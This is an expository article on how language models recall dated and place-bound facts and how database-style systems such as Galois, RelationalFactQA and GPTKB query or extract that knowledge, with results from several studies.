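YAGO2 generates the last three lines automatically. Under one rule, a birth happens when the person's existence begins, so YAGO2 copies Dylan's date of birth to the fact about his birthplace. Another rule takes the location of a birth from the triple's object.

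The software finds who held an office on a given date by applying the same interval test as in the chancellor query. The test also works for people who held an office twice, such as Shinzo Abe, who was prime minister of Japan from 2006 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2020. YAGO2 stores such a repeated fact as two identical triples with different identifiers, so each start date stays with its own end date. The year 2010 falls outside both terms, so a query for that year correctly leaves Abe out.

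In a companion paper, also titled *YAGO2*, Hoffart, Suchanek and colleagues present a query language that adds time and place to the triple pattern. A user can search for companies founded `during [1910,2010]` and limit the results to those near San Francisco. The user can also replace the interval with the name of an event, such as World War II, which the software converts into dates.

The test works only when the dates are precise enough, however. YAGO2 has Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds ending in 1977, with no month or day, which doesn't settle whether they were still married that March. Of its 447 million facts, a little over 30 million had a time and 17 million a place. Some undated facts, such as the ISBN of a book, hardly need a date. But YAGO2 also leaves facts about capitals and prizes undated unless Wikipedia's information boxes supply the date, because Hoffart and colleagues preferred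 a missing date to a wrong one.

### Asking without a date

Suppose that the training text completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Merkel 70% of the time, Scholz 20% and Merz 10%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will give Merkel a probability of 70%, years after she left office. In general, for a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$, the model's answer to an undated question is a mixture over the years $t$:

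$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_t P(t \mid s, r)\,P(o \mid s, r, t)$$

The weight $P(t \mid s, r)$ depends on how much of the text about this subject and relation describes each year. Long or newsworthy terms of office get more weight.

If the question gives a date, the sum reduces to the single term $P(o \mid s, r, t)$. To answer correctly, the model has to connect the subject, the relation and the year with one another, because three separate associations aren't enough. Horst Köhler was president of Germany in 2008, but a model that just added up its associations with Germany, high office and 2008 could easily answer "Merkel".

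The first large test of this was Dhingra, Cole and colleagues' *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). From Wikidata they built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions about nine relations, such as a player's team or a politician's position. Each question belongs to a year between 2010 and 2020. They then trained Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018 in three ways. These are the F1 scores on TempLAMA for the version with about 740 million parameters:

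| Training | Questions about 2010–2018 | Questions about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All years together, no dates | 28.1% | 19.8% |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5% | 21.8% |
| One model, with the year written before each text | 29.6% | 22.2% |

The errors of the model without dates fit the mixture account. Asked who headed the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the model with dates correctly named David Cameron. Asked for Peyton Manning's team in 2014, the model without dates named the Indianapolis Colts, which he had already left. It also did worse than the single-year models on answers that were valid for less than five years, and better on those that lasted longer.

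Adding the year raised the score by only 1.5 points on the years covered by the training text, partly because TempLAMA contains so many long-lasting facts. According to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), 70.69% of TempLAMA's questions have the answer that is most frequent for their subject. A model that knew each subject's usual answer could therefore ignore the year and still get most questions right. A fair test of dated recall has to check whether the answer changes when the year does.

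Current chat models probably don't simply mix answers from different years either. In 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues studied how models treat an undated question as if it referred to a particular current year. If that year is out of date, the answer will be too.

### Memorizing millions of dated facts

T5 learned its facts from news, so nobody could say exactly which ones it had seen. *Can Language Models Serve as Temporal Knowledge Bases?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used Heinzerling and Inui's method of training a model directly on Wikidata statements, but kept the dates and all the correct objects. Its data set, LAMA-TK, has 639,000 facts in sentences such as "Michael Jordan played for Washington Wizards from 2001 to 2003". Zhao, Zhao and colleagues hid the subject, object, start date or end date to make 2.48 million statements to complete, 15% of which had more than one right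 answer.

A 12-layer RoBERTa model with random starting weights completed 86% of these statements correctly. The pretrained version did worse, apparently because of the conflicting statements. When Zhao and colleagues left these out of training, it completed 97% of the single-answer statements correctly. When they included them, that score fell to 84%, although the single-answer statements were about other facts. This may be because training never converges on a statement with several answers. Each training step on one answer lowers the probability of the others, which changes weights that are also used for unrelated facts.

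On the statements with several answers, the model's first choice was correct 79% of the time, but its top five included fewer than half of all the correct answers. Dates reduced the number of conflicts but did not remove them, because a team has many players in the same season.

The dates were also hard to retrieve. In a further experiment, the models memorized the start and end dates of 100,000 terms of office almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues then asked for one date at a time, as in "Barack Obama was elected president of the United States in ___". The pretrained 12-layer model was right 12% of the time. In training, it had always seen the other date ("from ___ to 2017"), so it had learned to infer 2009 partly from 2017. Removing the other date from 10% of the training examples raised accuracy to 38%. Removing it from all of them raised accuracy to 49%, but then no example showed which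 start date went with which end date, and the model could no longer distinguish Abe's two terms.

The researchers also ran a test similar to the interval test. The models memorized facts such as "François Hollande held the position of president of the French Republic from 2012 to 2017", and then had to name his position in a year in between, such as 2015. Each person had at least one other fact that the models could confuse with the right one. The pretrained 12-layer model answered 34% of these questions correctly, and 31% when "served as" replaced the original wording. The randomly initialized model scored 41% with the original wording and 1% with the new wording. A database that has stored both dates can answer for any year between them, but these models mostly couldn't, even right after memorizing the facts.

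### Thirteen relations between two periods

"In 2015" is the simplest kind of time limit. Questions can also ask about terms that began before one date and ended after another, or that overlapped a given period. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen showed that two intervals can stand in exactly 13 relations to each other. Here are five of them, applied to the terms of Schröder, Merkel and Scholz and the period from 1 January 2005 to 1 January 2022:

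| Relation | The term of office | Result |
|---|---|---|
| before | ended before the period began | nobody |
| overlap | began before the period and ended within it | Schröder |
| during | began and ended within the period | Merkel |
| overlapped-by | began within the period and ended after it | Scholz |
| contain | began before the period and ended after it | nobody |

In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) use all 13 relations to generate questions automatically. Their software writes a database query with one of the relations as a condition and runs it to get the correct answer. GPT-4o then translates the query into ordinary English. Depending on the dates, a question may have several answers, one or none. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and open models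 of the same period.

The test had a closed-book version and an open-book one, in which the prompt contained the relevant history (for example, all US presidents with their dates) mixed with irrelevant rows. An answer counted only if the names and the dates needed to justify them were both correct. If nobody fitted, the model had to respond that there was no answer. The closed-book scores for four of the larger models were:

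| Closed-book | Several answers | One answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 65.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 | 20.2% | 61.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.6% | 59.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 19.1% | 57.5% | 20.1% |

With the facts in the prompt, the same models scored:

| Open-book | Several answers | One answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.2% | 43.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 49.9% | 45.0% |
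| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.4% | 33.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 37.7% | 57.0% | 49.1% |

Having the facts in the prompt helped the models with questions that called for a list and questions that had no answer, as one would expect. But all four models did worse on questions with one answer when the prompt contained that answer. This is hard to explain if both versions used the same questions and scoring, so small differences between the two tables mean little.

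The open-book scores are low for a task that needs no recall, so these models evidently had trouble comparing dates even when they could read them. They did best when the two intervals were equal and worst with "contain" and "overlap", which require checking both ends of a term. Newer models are very likely better at comparing dates, but they still have to recall the dates first.

When a question has no answer, a date in it can easily mislead a model. One model, asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, named Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. Familiar facts may make such errors more likely. In another open-book test, about invented hospital patients, GPT-3.5 recognized every question that had no answer, but it recognized only 17.9% of them when the questions were about real facts. The patient questions may also have been simpler.

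Written reasoning can make a model too cautious. When a prompt had GPT-3.5 write out a timeline first, the model recognized 97.1% of the closed-book questions without an answer, up from 56.8%. But its score on questions with one answer fell from 38.7% to 12.7%, because it responded "no answer" far too often.

Accuracy also depends on the period a question asks about. Across countries, athletes and organizations, closed-book scores were highest for 2010 to 2015 and clearly lower for 2020 to 2025. The low scores for recent years fit the mixture account, since the web had less time to accumulate text about those years before developers collected the training data.

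### The right name with the wrong date

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues asked the eight models who currently holds an office or which team an athlete currently plays for, and since when. On the facts from Wikipedia, the models gave the right name 56.9% of the time on average, but both the right name and the right date only 35.2% of the time, so almost four in ten correct names came with a wrong or missing date.

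| Model | Right name | Right name and date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |

Gemma does better than Llama when only names count, but much worse when dates count too. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human checkers 91.1% of the time, which is accurate enough for gaps of this size.

A wrong start date can lead to wrong answers to other questions, even though it may not matter to a user who only wants to know who is king of Sweden. If a model has learned that Scholz succeeded Merkel but puts the handover in September 2021, when Germany held its election, it will name the wrong chancellor for October and November of that year. Small errors in a start or end date matter most for questions about times close to that date, just as small errors in a population figure matter most when the figure is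 close to the threshold in the question.

### How a year selects an answer

"In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with Real Madrid, and the same sentence about 2020 with Juventus. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced how the year affects the answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used TempLAMA but avoided its main weakness by keeping only subjects for which the model gave different correct answers for at least two years. They blocked attention to the year at different positions and layers, and found that the year affects the answer by two routes.

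The first runs through the subject. In the early and middle layers, the tokens of Ronaldo's name take in information from the year, which appears earlier in the prompt, and the vector at the end of the name comes to represent Ronaldo in 2010. The researchers moved such vectors from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's, and hardly affected the answers for other years. The change is mostly specific to the person, since a general "2010" component estimated from other subjects had at most about a quarter of the effect. The relation ("played for") then determines which attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, read the answer out of the subject's vector.

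In the second route, information from the year bypasses the subject and goes directly to the last position in the prompt, starting in the middle layers. Feed-forward layers near the top then use it to make one answer more likely. When Niwa and colleagues held the output of the feed-forward layers fixed, this route lost nearly all its effect.

Most answers used both routes, whose effects were roughly additive. The subject route's share of their combined effect depended on the relation, ranging from 64% to 75% for political positions and from 20% to 46% for sports teams. The four models largely matched in which facts relied more on which route, though nobody yet knows why.

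Earlier work concentrated on attention heads, and in 2025 Park and colleagues identified some that specialize in dated facts. Niwa and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the subject changed mainly with the year, and removed what these heads took from the subject. Only 2% to 5% of the answers changed, compared with 52% to 67% when they did the same with heads that responded mainly to the relation. The two findings are compatible, because a head that specializes in time could read the year rather than the subject. But it seems that the model combines the year with the subject and the relation in many places, and that no small set of heads checks whether a year falls within an interval.

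These experiments don't show that the models compare 2010 with the start and end dates of Ronaldo's contract. The models may have learned the answer for each year from text about that year. If so, they would do worse on years that few texts mention, whereas a database could answer for any year from the two dates.

Word order may also matter. In "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the name comes before the year. A model that reads left to right can't use the year when it processes the name, so the subject route isn't available at that point. Niwa and colleagues tested only prompts that begin with the year.

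### Facts limited by place

The legal age for buying beer is 16 in Germany and 21 in the United States. The prompt "The legal age for buying beer is" names no country, so it has more than one correct answer, like an undated question. A model trained mainly on English text will probably lean towards 21. Niwa and colleagues suggest that naming a place could select among stored answers as naming a year does, but they have not tested this.

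A place can qualify a fact by locating an event or by limiting where the fact is true. YAGO2's `occursIn` usually records where something happened, such as Dylan's birth in Duluth. That fact is true everywhere, whereas a drinking age applies only in a particular place.

Places also need a different test from dates. Because places have no order, a database has to check whether one lies inside another. YAGO2 stores every location, even a country, as a single point, so coordinates alone can't show whether one place contains another. Instead, it uses chains of `isLocatedIn` facts, which put Berlin in Germany and Germany in Europe. A rule that holds throughout Germany then applies in Berlin too, unless the city has its own exception.

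The simplest way to store a fact that depends on a place is to make the place part of the subject. Two of Kim and colleagues' databases do this. One lists whether each country permits same-sex couples to marry or adopt, and the other lists carbon taxes by jurisdiction. Each entry also has dates, so the answer depends on both time and place. On average, the models gave the correct current legal position 83.5% of the time, but gave both the position and its date correctly 40.7% of the time. For carbon taxes, the figures were 48.2% and 23.1%.

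The questions offered only two options, "legal" and "illegal", which makes the 83.5% less impressive. Granite 3.1, the smallest open model in the test, had the highest score, 90.1%, but got both the legal status and the date right in only 28.6% of cases. It probably favoured the more common option. Kim and colleagues also always named the country, so the results don't show what a model does when a question names no place, or names a city when the law is national.

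### Closing one interval and opening another

When Merz succeeded Scholz, a curator only had to record the end of one term and the start of another. If the store also has Merz's birthplace, a query for the current chancellor's place of birth now returns Brilon instead of Osnabrück, though nobody has edited a birthplace. A query for the chancellor in 2023 still returns Scholz.

Dhingra and colleagues updated language models by training them further on news from 2019. Training on the new articles alone made the models forget older facts, so the researchers mixed in articles from earlier years. The model trained without dates improved on facts from 2019 but got worse on those from 2010 to 2018. The model trained with the year in front of each text lost very little as long as no more than 60% of the examples were new. With an even mix of old and new examples, it needed 10,000 further steps to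 match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The year presumably kept the new facts from interfering with the old ones.

No model in that study could predict the facts that changed after its training, and a model can at best become less certain. When Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the question forward to 2029, the confidence of the model trained with dates fell faster for facts that had changed before than for those that hadn't.

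Further training is a slow way to correct a single fact, so researchers have developed methods that edit the weights directly. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. The subject of a fact, here "the chancellor of Germany", produces a vector of activations $k$ inside the layer, which the matrix $W_F$ turns into the output $W_F k$. To make the output a new vector $v$ that leads to "Merz", the method adds one term to the matrix:

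$$W_F' = W_F + \frac{(v - W_F k)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top} k}$$

Multiplying $W_F'$ by $k$ gives $v$, as intended. For any other activations $k'$, the output shifts in the same direction by an amount proportional to $u^{\top} k'$. Meng and colleagues choose $u$ to keep this shift small for ordinary text.

Such an edit differs from a database update partly because its formula doesn't include a date. If "the chancellor of Germany in 2023" produces nearly the same activations as the undated phrase, the edit changes that answer to Merz as well, overwriting a fact that is still true. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest that a year at the start of the prompt changes the subject's vector, which might protect some older facts, but nobody designed the edit to use this.

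An edit made with the formula may also leave the answers to related questions unchanged. For example, "Which office does Friedrich Merz hold?" starts from his name and so produces different activations.

The same weakness appears in questions that chain the new fact with others. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE to test this. One kind of question asks who is married to the prime minister after an edit has changed who the prime minister is. The editing methods of the time usually got models to repeat the new fact but failed badly on questions that depended on it. Models are poor at chaining facts silently even without an edit, which explains part of the failure. Shortcuts may explain some of the rest, because correcting the prime minister's name can't help a model that connects "the prime minister's wife" directly with a name.

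Even the success with single facts was partly an artefact of the tests. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues found that editing methods did much worse when models had to write their answers unaided. Earlier tests had often supplied the correct preceding words at each step, so one mistake couldn't lead to the next. In 2026, Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can hold separate copies of a fact for different kinds of task, so an edit to one copy may leave the others unchanged.

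The alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, but the software that selects facts for the prompt then has to take account of dates. Common search methods look for similar wording, so they can return a passage about the wrong year. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a question about the host of the 7th Winter Olympics, held in 1956, brought up a passage about the 1964 Games. In *Plan of Knowledge*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a search model to avoid this error by showing it false copies of each fact, some with only the date changed. Their system sorts the facts it finds by time before a language model answers.

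## Running database queries against a model's memory

Real queries usually combine more than one type of question. Finding the chancellors from places with more than 100,000 people requires listing every chancellor, looking up each one's birthplace, and checking whether its population exceeds the limit. A model that answers in a single pass has to do all of this while it writes. Alternatively, database software can plan the steps and query the model only for facts.

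### Tables with no rows

*Querying Large Language Models with SQL* (Saeed, De Cao and Papotti, 2023) presents Galois, a prototype that runs SQL queries against a language model's memory. In an ordinary SQL table, each row describes one entity, and a column called the key identifies that entity. Galois's tables have names and columns but no rows, so when a query needs rows, the software prompts a language model for them.

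An ordinary database planner first splits the query into operations. Galois turns the ones that need facts into prompts. It prompts the model for keys, such as the names of cities, and repeats the request until the model returns no new ones. For each key, it then requests an attribute, such as the city's mayor, or checks a condition, such as whether the city has more than a million people. Galois cleans up the answers, for example by converting "1k" to 1000, and Python code does the joins, counts and averages.

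In SQL, the chancellor query could look like this:

```
SELECT c.name
FROM chancellor c JOIN place p ON c.birthplace = p.name
WHERE p.population > 100000
```

Galois would first have the model list the chancellors and then ask where each was born. These steps take about a dozen short prompts of a kind that models handle well. But the query also names a second table, `place`, and Galois reads a table by listing its keys. It would therefore ask the model to name potentially every place in the world and check the population of each. If Osnabrück were missing from that list, Scholz would be missing from the result, even if the model could give both his birthplace and its population when asked.

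A user can avoid this by defining a single table with the columns `name`, `birthplace` and `birthplace_population`. The software then needs only the list of chancellors and two facts about each. The answer may differ even though the question is the same. Saeed and colleagues discuss a similar pair of queries about cities and their mayors' birth dates, and leave open how to guarantee that both return the same rows.

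They tested Galois on 46 queries about general topics such as geography and airports, which they took from Spider, a public collection of databases and questions. The table shows the percentage of cells that matched the correct result when the model was GPT-3.5, with numbers counted as correct if they were within 5%:

| Method | All queries | Selections only | Aggregates | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
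| Galois | 50% | 80% | 29% | 0% |
| Plain English question | 44% | 71% | 20% | 8% |
| Plain English with a worked example of reasoning | 41% | 71% | 13% | 0% |

Joins scored zero, even though the join is the one step that code performs without error. The model wrote Italy's country code as "IT" in one table and "ITA" in the other, and the code couldn't link the two because it needs exact matches. A knowledge base avoids this by giving Italy one identifier everywhere. A model that writes out a chain of thought can also ignore the difference.

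### Deciding what to ask

Asking for every cell separately takes many prompts. Galois needed about 110 per query with GPT-3. Databases save work by applying conditions as early as possible, and Galois could do the same by putting the condition in the first prompt ("list the cities with more than a million people"). This takes fewer prompts, but each one is harder to answer.

*Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Galois around this trade-off. Before running a query, the new version asks the model to rate its confidence in each condition as high or low. If only one condition gets a high rating, that condition goes into the prompt and code applies the others. If several do, they all go in, and if none does, the model fetches rows without any conditions. For a query about European cities with over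 a million people and more than 15 private hospitals, the model might give a high rating only to the population condition. It would then list the large cities and how many private hospitals each has, and code would keep those with more than 15.

The software also chooses between two ways of fetching rows. A Table-Scan asks for complete rows at once, while a Key-Scan asks for the keys and then fills in one row per prompt. To decide, it asks the model for its confidence $c$ in listing the keys, and calculates

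$$\text{conf}(q) = c^{\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of columns the query returns. For Llama 3.1 70B, it uses a Key-Scan if the result exceeds 0.6. A confidence of 0.9 therefore leads to a Key-Scan for four columns ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$) but a Table-Scan for five ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). On the geography queries, this rule picked the better of the two methods 75% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%.

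Across 77 queries answered from the memory of Llama 3.1 70B, the results were:

| Method | Whole rows right | Average score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English question | 0.065 | 0.254 | 0.83 million |
| SQL query given to the model | 0.351 | 0.481 | 0.33 million |
| 2023 Galois, one prompt per cell | 0.389 | 0.531 | 19.71 million |
| New Galois, all conditions in the prompt | 0.448 | 0.592 | 0.95 million |
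| New Galois, with both choices | 0.464 | 0.622 | 1.72 million |

The average score combines a measure of whole rows with two more lenient measures, one for individual cells and one for the number of rows. The new version beat the old one while using less than a tenth as many tokens. Better planning could raise the score only a little further. When the researchers ran every possible plan and kept the best one for each query, the average rose only from 0.622 to 0.666, so most of the remaining errors must come from the facts the model supplies.

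In a comparison similar to the chancellor example, the researchers wrote 13 queries about presidents of the United States and repeated them for Venezuela, changing only the country. Galois scored 0.862 for the United States and 0.482 for Venezuela.

### RelationalFactQA

Most of the same researchers then built a larger test, *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), which pairs 696 questions with SQL queries and correct result tables. Software generated 71% of the questions from YAGO tables on subjects such as Nobel laureates, chemical elements and airports. The rest came from existing collections, including Spider. The answers average 27 rows and 5 columns, but a few huge tables raise the row average. Three-quarters of the answers have eight rows or fewer, and the largest has 904.

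The test covered nine models, ranging from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each model received the question in plain English, as SQL, or in a split form in which the model supplied the underlying rows and code processed them, much as in Galois. The models had no tools, and the software kept prompting for more rows until the model returned none.

The researchers scored each table in two ways. Cell-level F1 pools all the cells and ignores which row they belong to. Tuple similarity is the share of rows in the correct table that the answer reproduces with every cell right. Suppose a model lists Schröder, Merkel and Scholz with their birthplaces and the population of each birthplace, but swaps the populations of Hamburg and Osnabrück. All nine values are present, so F1 is 1, but tuple similarity is 1/3 because only Schröder's row is right.

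| Model | English: F1 | English: rows | SQL: F1 | SQL: rows | Split: F1 | Split: rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.096 | 0.693 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.595 | 0.185 | 0.651 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.620 | 0.155 | 0.677 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.440 | 0.076 | 0.346 | 0.042 | 0.477 | 0.090 |

GPT-4.1 had the best score for whole rows, 0.247, well below its F1 of 0.654. Most of the gap arises because every cell in a row must be right, just as every item in a complete list must be. If 65.4% of cells were right, independently of one another, a row of five cells would be completely right only $0.654^5 \approx 12\%$ of the time. GPT-4.1's score was about twice that, probably because its errors cluster in certain rows and because many of the tables are narrow.

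Plain English beat SQL for seven of the nine models. In the Galois experiments, SQL had scored almost twice as high as plain English, with a similar Llama model and similar measures. The new Galois's 144% improvement over plain English therefore depends heavily on an unusually weak baseline. GPT-4.1 did far better when the same questions were in English, so missing facts can't explain its poor results with SQL.

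### Conditions, joins, counts and order

Satriani and colleagues also broke the scores down by the operations in the query. These figures are the average of F1 and tuple similarity, and a question can belong to more than one category:

| Query contains | Questions | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, SQL | GPT-4.1, split | Qwen3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 10 | 0.845 | 0.399 | 0.995 | 0.787 |
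| Text condition | 294 | 0.466 | 0.252 | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| Numerical condition | 148 | 0.390 | 0.197 | 0.382 | 0.420 |
| Aggregation | 49 | 0.447 | 0.229 | 0.353 | 0.366 |
| Join | 67 | 0.461 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.356 |
| Ordering | 17 | 0.441 | 0.349 | 0.437 | 0.222 |

GPT-4.1 produced nearly perfect tables when questions had no condition, though there were only ten such questions. When questions were asked in plain English, adding any condition roughly halved its score. Among the larger categories, numerical conditions lowered the score most, which is consistent with models' trouble with range queries.

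When asked for Americans born in 1937, a model listed several Americans and gave 1937 as the birth year for all of them, including those born in other years. It had copied the condition into the answer instead of using it to choose the rows. Filtering the results in code would not catch this error, because every row appears to satisfy the condition. It is safer to ask for birth years without mentioning 1937, and then filter.

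GPT-4.1 scored higher on joins than on numerical conditions when asked in plain English, so joins were not especially hard for it. Its join score of 0.091 with the split method reflects the software, which couldn't yet join several tables. This limitation also lowers the split method's overall average, which is 0.433 against 0.450 for plain English. Without the 67 join questions, the split method scores higher, at about 0.47 against 0.45.

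An accurate count requires a complete list. A model that recalls only 28 of an award's 30 winners will count 28 even if its arithmetic is correct, and an average will also shift if the missing rows are unusual. Doing the arithmetic in code removes only the arithmetic errors. The researchers examined 100 imperfect answers by GPT-4.1, where wrong aggregates accounted for 1% and missing rows for 30%. Most of the missing rows were in queries with numerical conditions.

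The figures for ordering are weak evidence of whether rows come back in the right order, because both measures treat the result as a set and give the same rows the same score in any order. In a system like Galois, code sorts the rows anyway, so the order is only as accurate as the recalled values.

### Wider tables lose rows

Tuple similarity fell as tables got wider or longer. Part of the drop with width occurs because a wider row has more cells to get wrong. To remove this effect, Satriani and colleagues separately tested queries about the 23 players in Italy's squad at the 2016 European football championship. They asked for more and more columns, such as each player's goals in each season, but scored only the surnames.

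When GPT-4.1 had to give only surnames, its F1 was 1.0. With 53 columns it was 0.516. That is exactly the score for eight correct surnames and no wrong ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 8}{8 + 23} \approx 0.516$$

The model probably stopped after about a third of the players rather than confusing them. A full answer would have had more than 1,200 cells, and the researchers note that long answers sometimes broke off at the output length limit. The result therefore partly reflects how much a model will write in a single response.

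With the number of columns fixed at 30, the surnames were most accurate when they came first and less accurate as they moved towards the middle, so length can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that a model that writes the surname first can use it to recall the other values. Otherwise, it has to write a player's goals and clubs before naming him. The order of a list's items affects recall in a similar way.

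US counties gave the most extreme result. When asked for each county's name and state, the model produced an almost perfect table. When the researchers added a column for area, the model returned only 51 rows instead of 3,246. Three of these were invented counties or had the wrong state, and 40 had the wrong area.

### Maricopa County

One of the wrong areas in the table was for Maricopa County, Arizona, which the model listed as 8,500 square miles. When the researchers asked about that county alone, the model gave the correct figure, 9,224. The weights therefore held the right figure, but the model did not recall it while writing the table. Satriani and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty composing facts into a table, rather than lacking the facts. This agrees with other evidence that models store more than they recall, and that a fact available in one format can be unavailable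 in another.

As evidence about tables in general, though, the example is thin. The researchers don't report how many of the wrong cells came out right when they asked for them separately. An earlier experiment suggests that the number can be small. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, had GPT-4 reproduce 100 Wikipedia tables, which averaged 78 rows and 7 columns, in three ways:

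| Method | F1 for keys | F1 for other cells | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table at once | 43.8% | 11.5% | 17.5% |
| Keys first, then row by row | 53.7% | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| Keys first, then cell by cell | 53.7% | 11.1% | 18.6% |

When asked for one cell at a time, GPT-4 found more rows because it could list the keys without filling in the rest, but it did no better on the other cells. This suggests that assembling the table wasn't the main problem. Many of the other cells were obscure statistics that GPT-4 had probably never stored or couldn't recall under any prompt. The marking was also strict, with a tolerance of only 0.1% for numbers, and 62% of the columns were numerical.

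The experiments point to two separate problems. When an answer has many rows and columns, a model leaves out rows and sometimes misstates values it could otherwise give correctly. Splitting the request repairs much of this, but it does little for obscure values, where the limit is what the model can recall at all. Maricopa is one of the largest and best-known counties in the country, so errors about it are more likely to come from assembling a long answer than from failed recall.

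### How reliable the scores are

RelationalFactQA counts a number as correct if it is within 10% of the true value. The wrong area for Maricopa County is 8% too low, so it would have counted as correct. The rule is even looser for dates, which the researchers reduced to years to treat them as numbers. If the tolerance applies to years as they describe it, any year from 1744 to 2130 would count as correct when the true answer is 1937.

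Other features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they are. Of the 100 imperfect answers, 43 contained a name that didn't match the expected spelling, such as "USA" for "United States of America". In another 41, the model misunderstood a column. For example, it explained the Greek roots of the word "hydrogen" when asked for the element's "origin", a mistake a person could easily have made, while the answer key had "primordial". These two kinds of error outnumber the missing rows, so a more careful benchmark might give quite different scores, though it's hard to tell in which direction.

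The models are also old. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and there seem to be no published RelationalFactQA scores for models released in 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, although they still make mistakes even on single facts. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 55.8% on questions they had to answer from memory. However, the facts in RelationalFactQA may be much easier.

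Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps with single facts, so it should help with tables too. The prompts in RelationalFactQA told models to return only the table, with no comments, which left most of them no room to write out intermediate steps. The test included one model that DeepSeek had derived from Llama 70B and trained to reason, but it did no better than Llama 3.3 70B on questions in plain English. Reasoning models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

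Handing joins and comparisons to code still looks sensible. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models complete tables about countries, football clubs and players, one version with real facts and another with some facts changed. Strong models could often look up a single value, but they were less reliable when a question required a join, a comparison or reasoning about time. They sometimes answered from memory even when the table gave a different value.

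### Letting the database keep the rows

More recent systems rarely ask a model for a whole table. *iPDB* (Kumarasinghe, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that still allows this. One of its example queries fills a new table with the age ratings for films in the United States, a short, well-known list that suits a model's memory. In most of the other examples, the rows already exist and the model adds a column, such as the language of each film in a table of titles, or judges a condition.

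*SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a model write such mixed queries from plain English. It can also use the model to join tables, for example by asking whether "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same company. This addresses the problem that made the first Galois score zero on joins. Asking about every pair of rows would be slow, so the system puts many rows into each prompt, which cuts the number of calls by 93% on average.

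One example question is how many students took a test at schools in counties with more than 2 million people. The database has the schools, their counties and the numbers of students, but no county populations, so the model supplies those. The model may still misjudge whether a county has more than 2 million people, but it can't fail to list a county, because the list comes from the database.

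## Moving the facts into a store that can be queried

Galois and its successors prompt the language model again for every query. Someone who expects many queries could instead prompt the model for its facts in bulk beforehand, save them in an explicit knowledge base, and search them with ordinary database software. Researchers call this materialization. The alternative is to keep the facts out of the weights from the start and have the model look them up as needed.

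### Copying facts out of GPT-4o mini

The main materialization project is GPTKB, the knowledge base whose entry for Chancellor of Germany leaves out Erhard, Kiesinger and Schmidt. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, describe how they built the first version from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. They started with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model for triples about him. The prompt told the model to give more triples for better-known subjects, because otherwise the number hardly varied.
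2. A second prompt picked out the objects that were named entities, such as MIT and Bush's birthplace, Everett in Massachusetts. Without this filter, early attempts drifted into translations and other facts about words.
3. Each new entity became a subject in turn, and the first two steps started again. The crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it at a depth of ten.
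4. Software then merged duplicates. It compared each relation name with the more common ones and merged it into the closest if the two were similar enough, which reduced 788,000 names to 567,000. It merged entities only if they were people with the same date of birth, similar names and 30% of their triples in common.

The crawl took 27 hours. The model returned facts for 2.9 million of the 5.8 million entities in the prompts, 101 million triples in all. Including trial runs, the project cost $3,500, or about a hundredth of a cent per true triple. An earlier estimate for knowledge bases built by hand was $2 to $6 per triple.

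### How accurate the copies are

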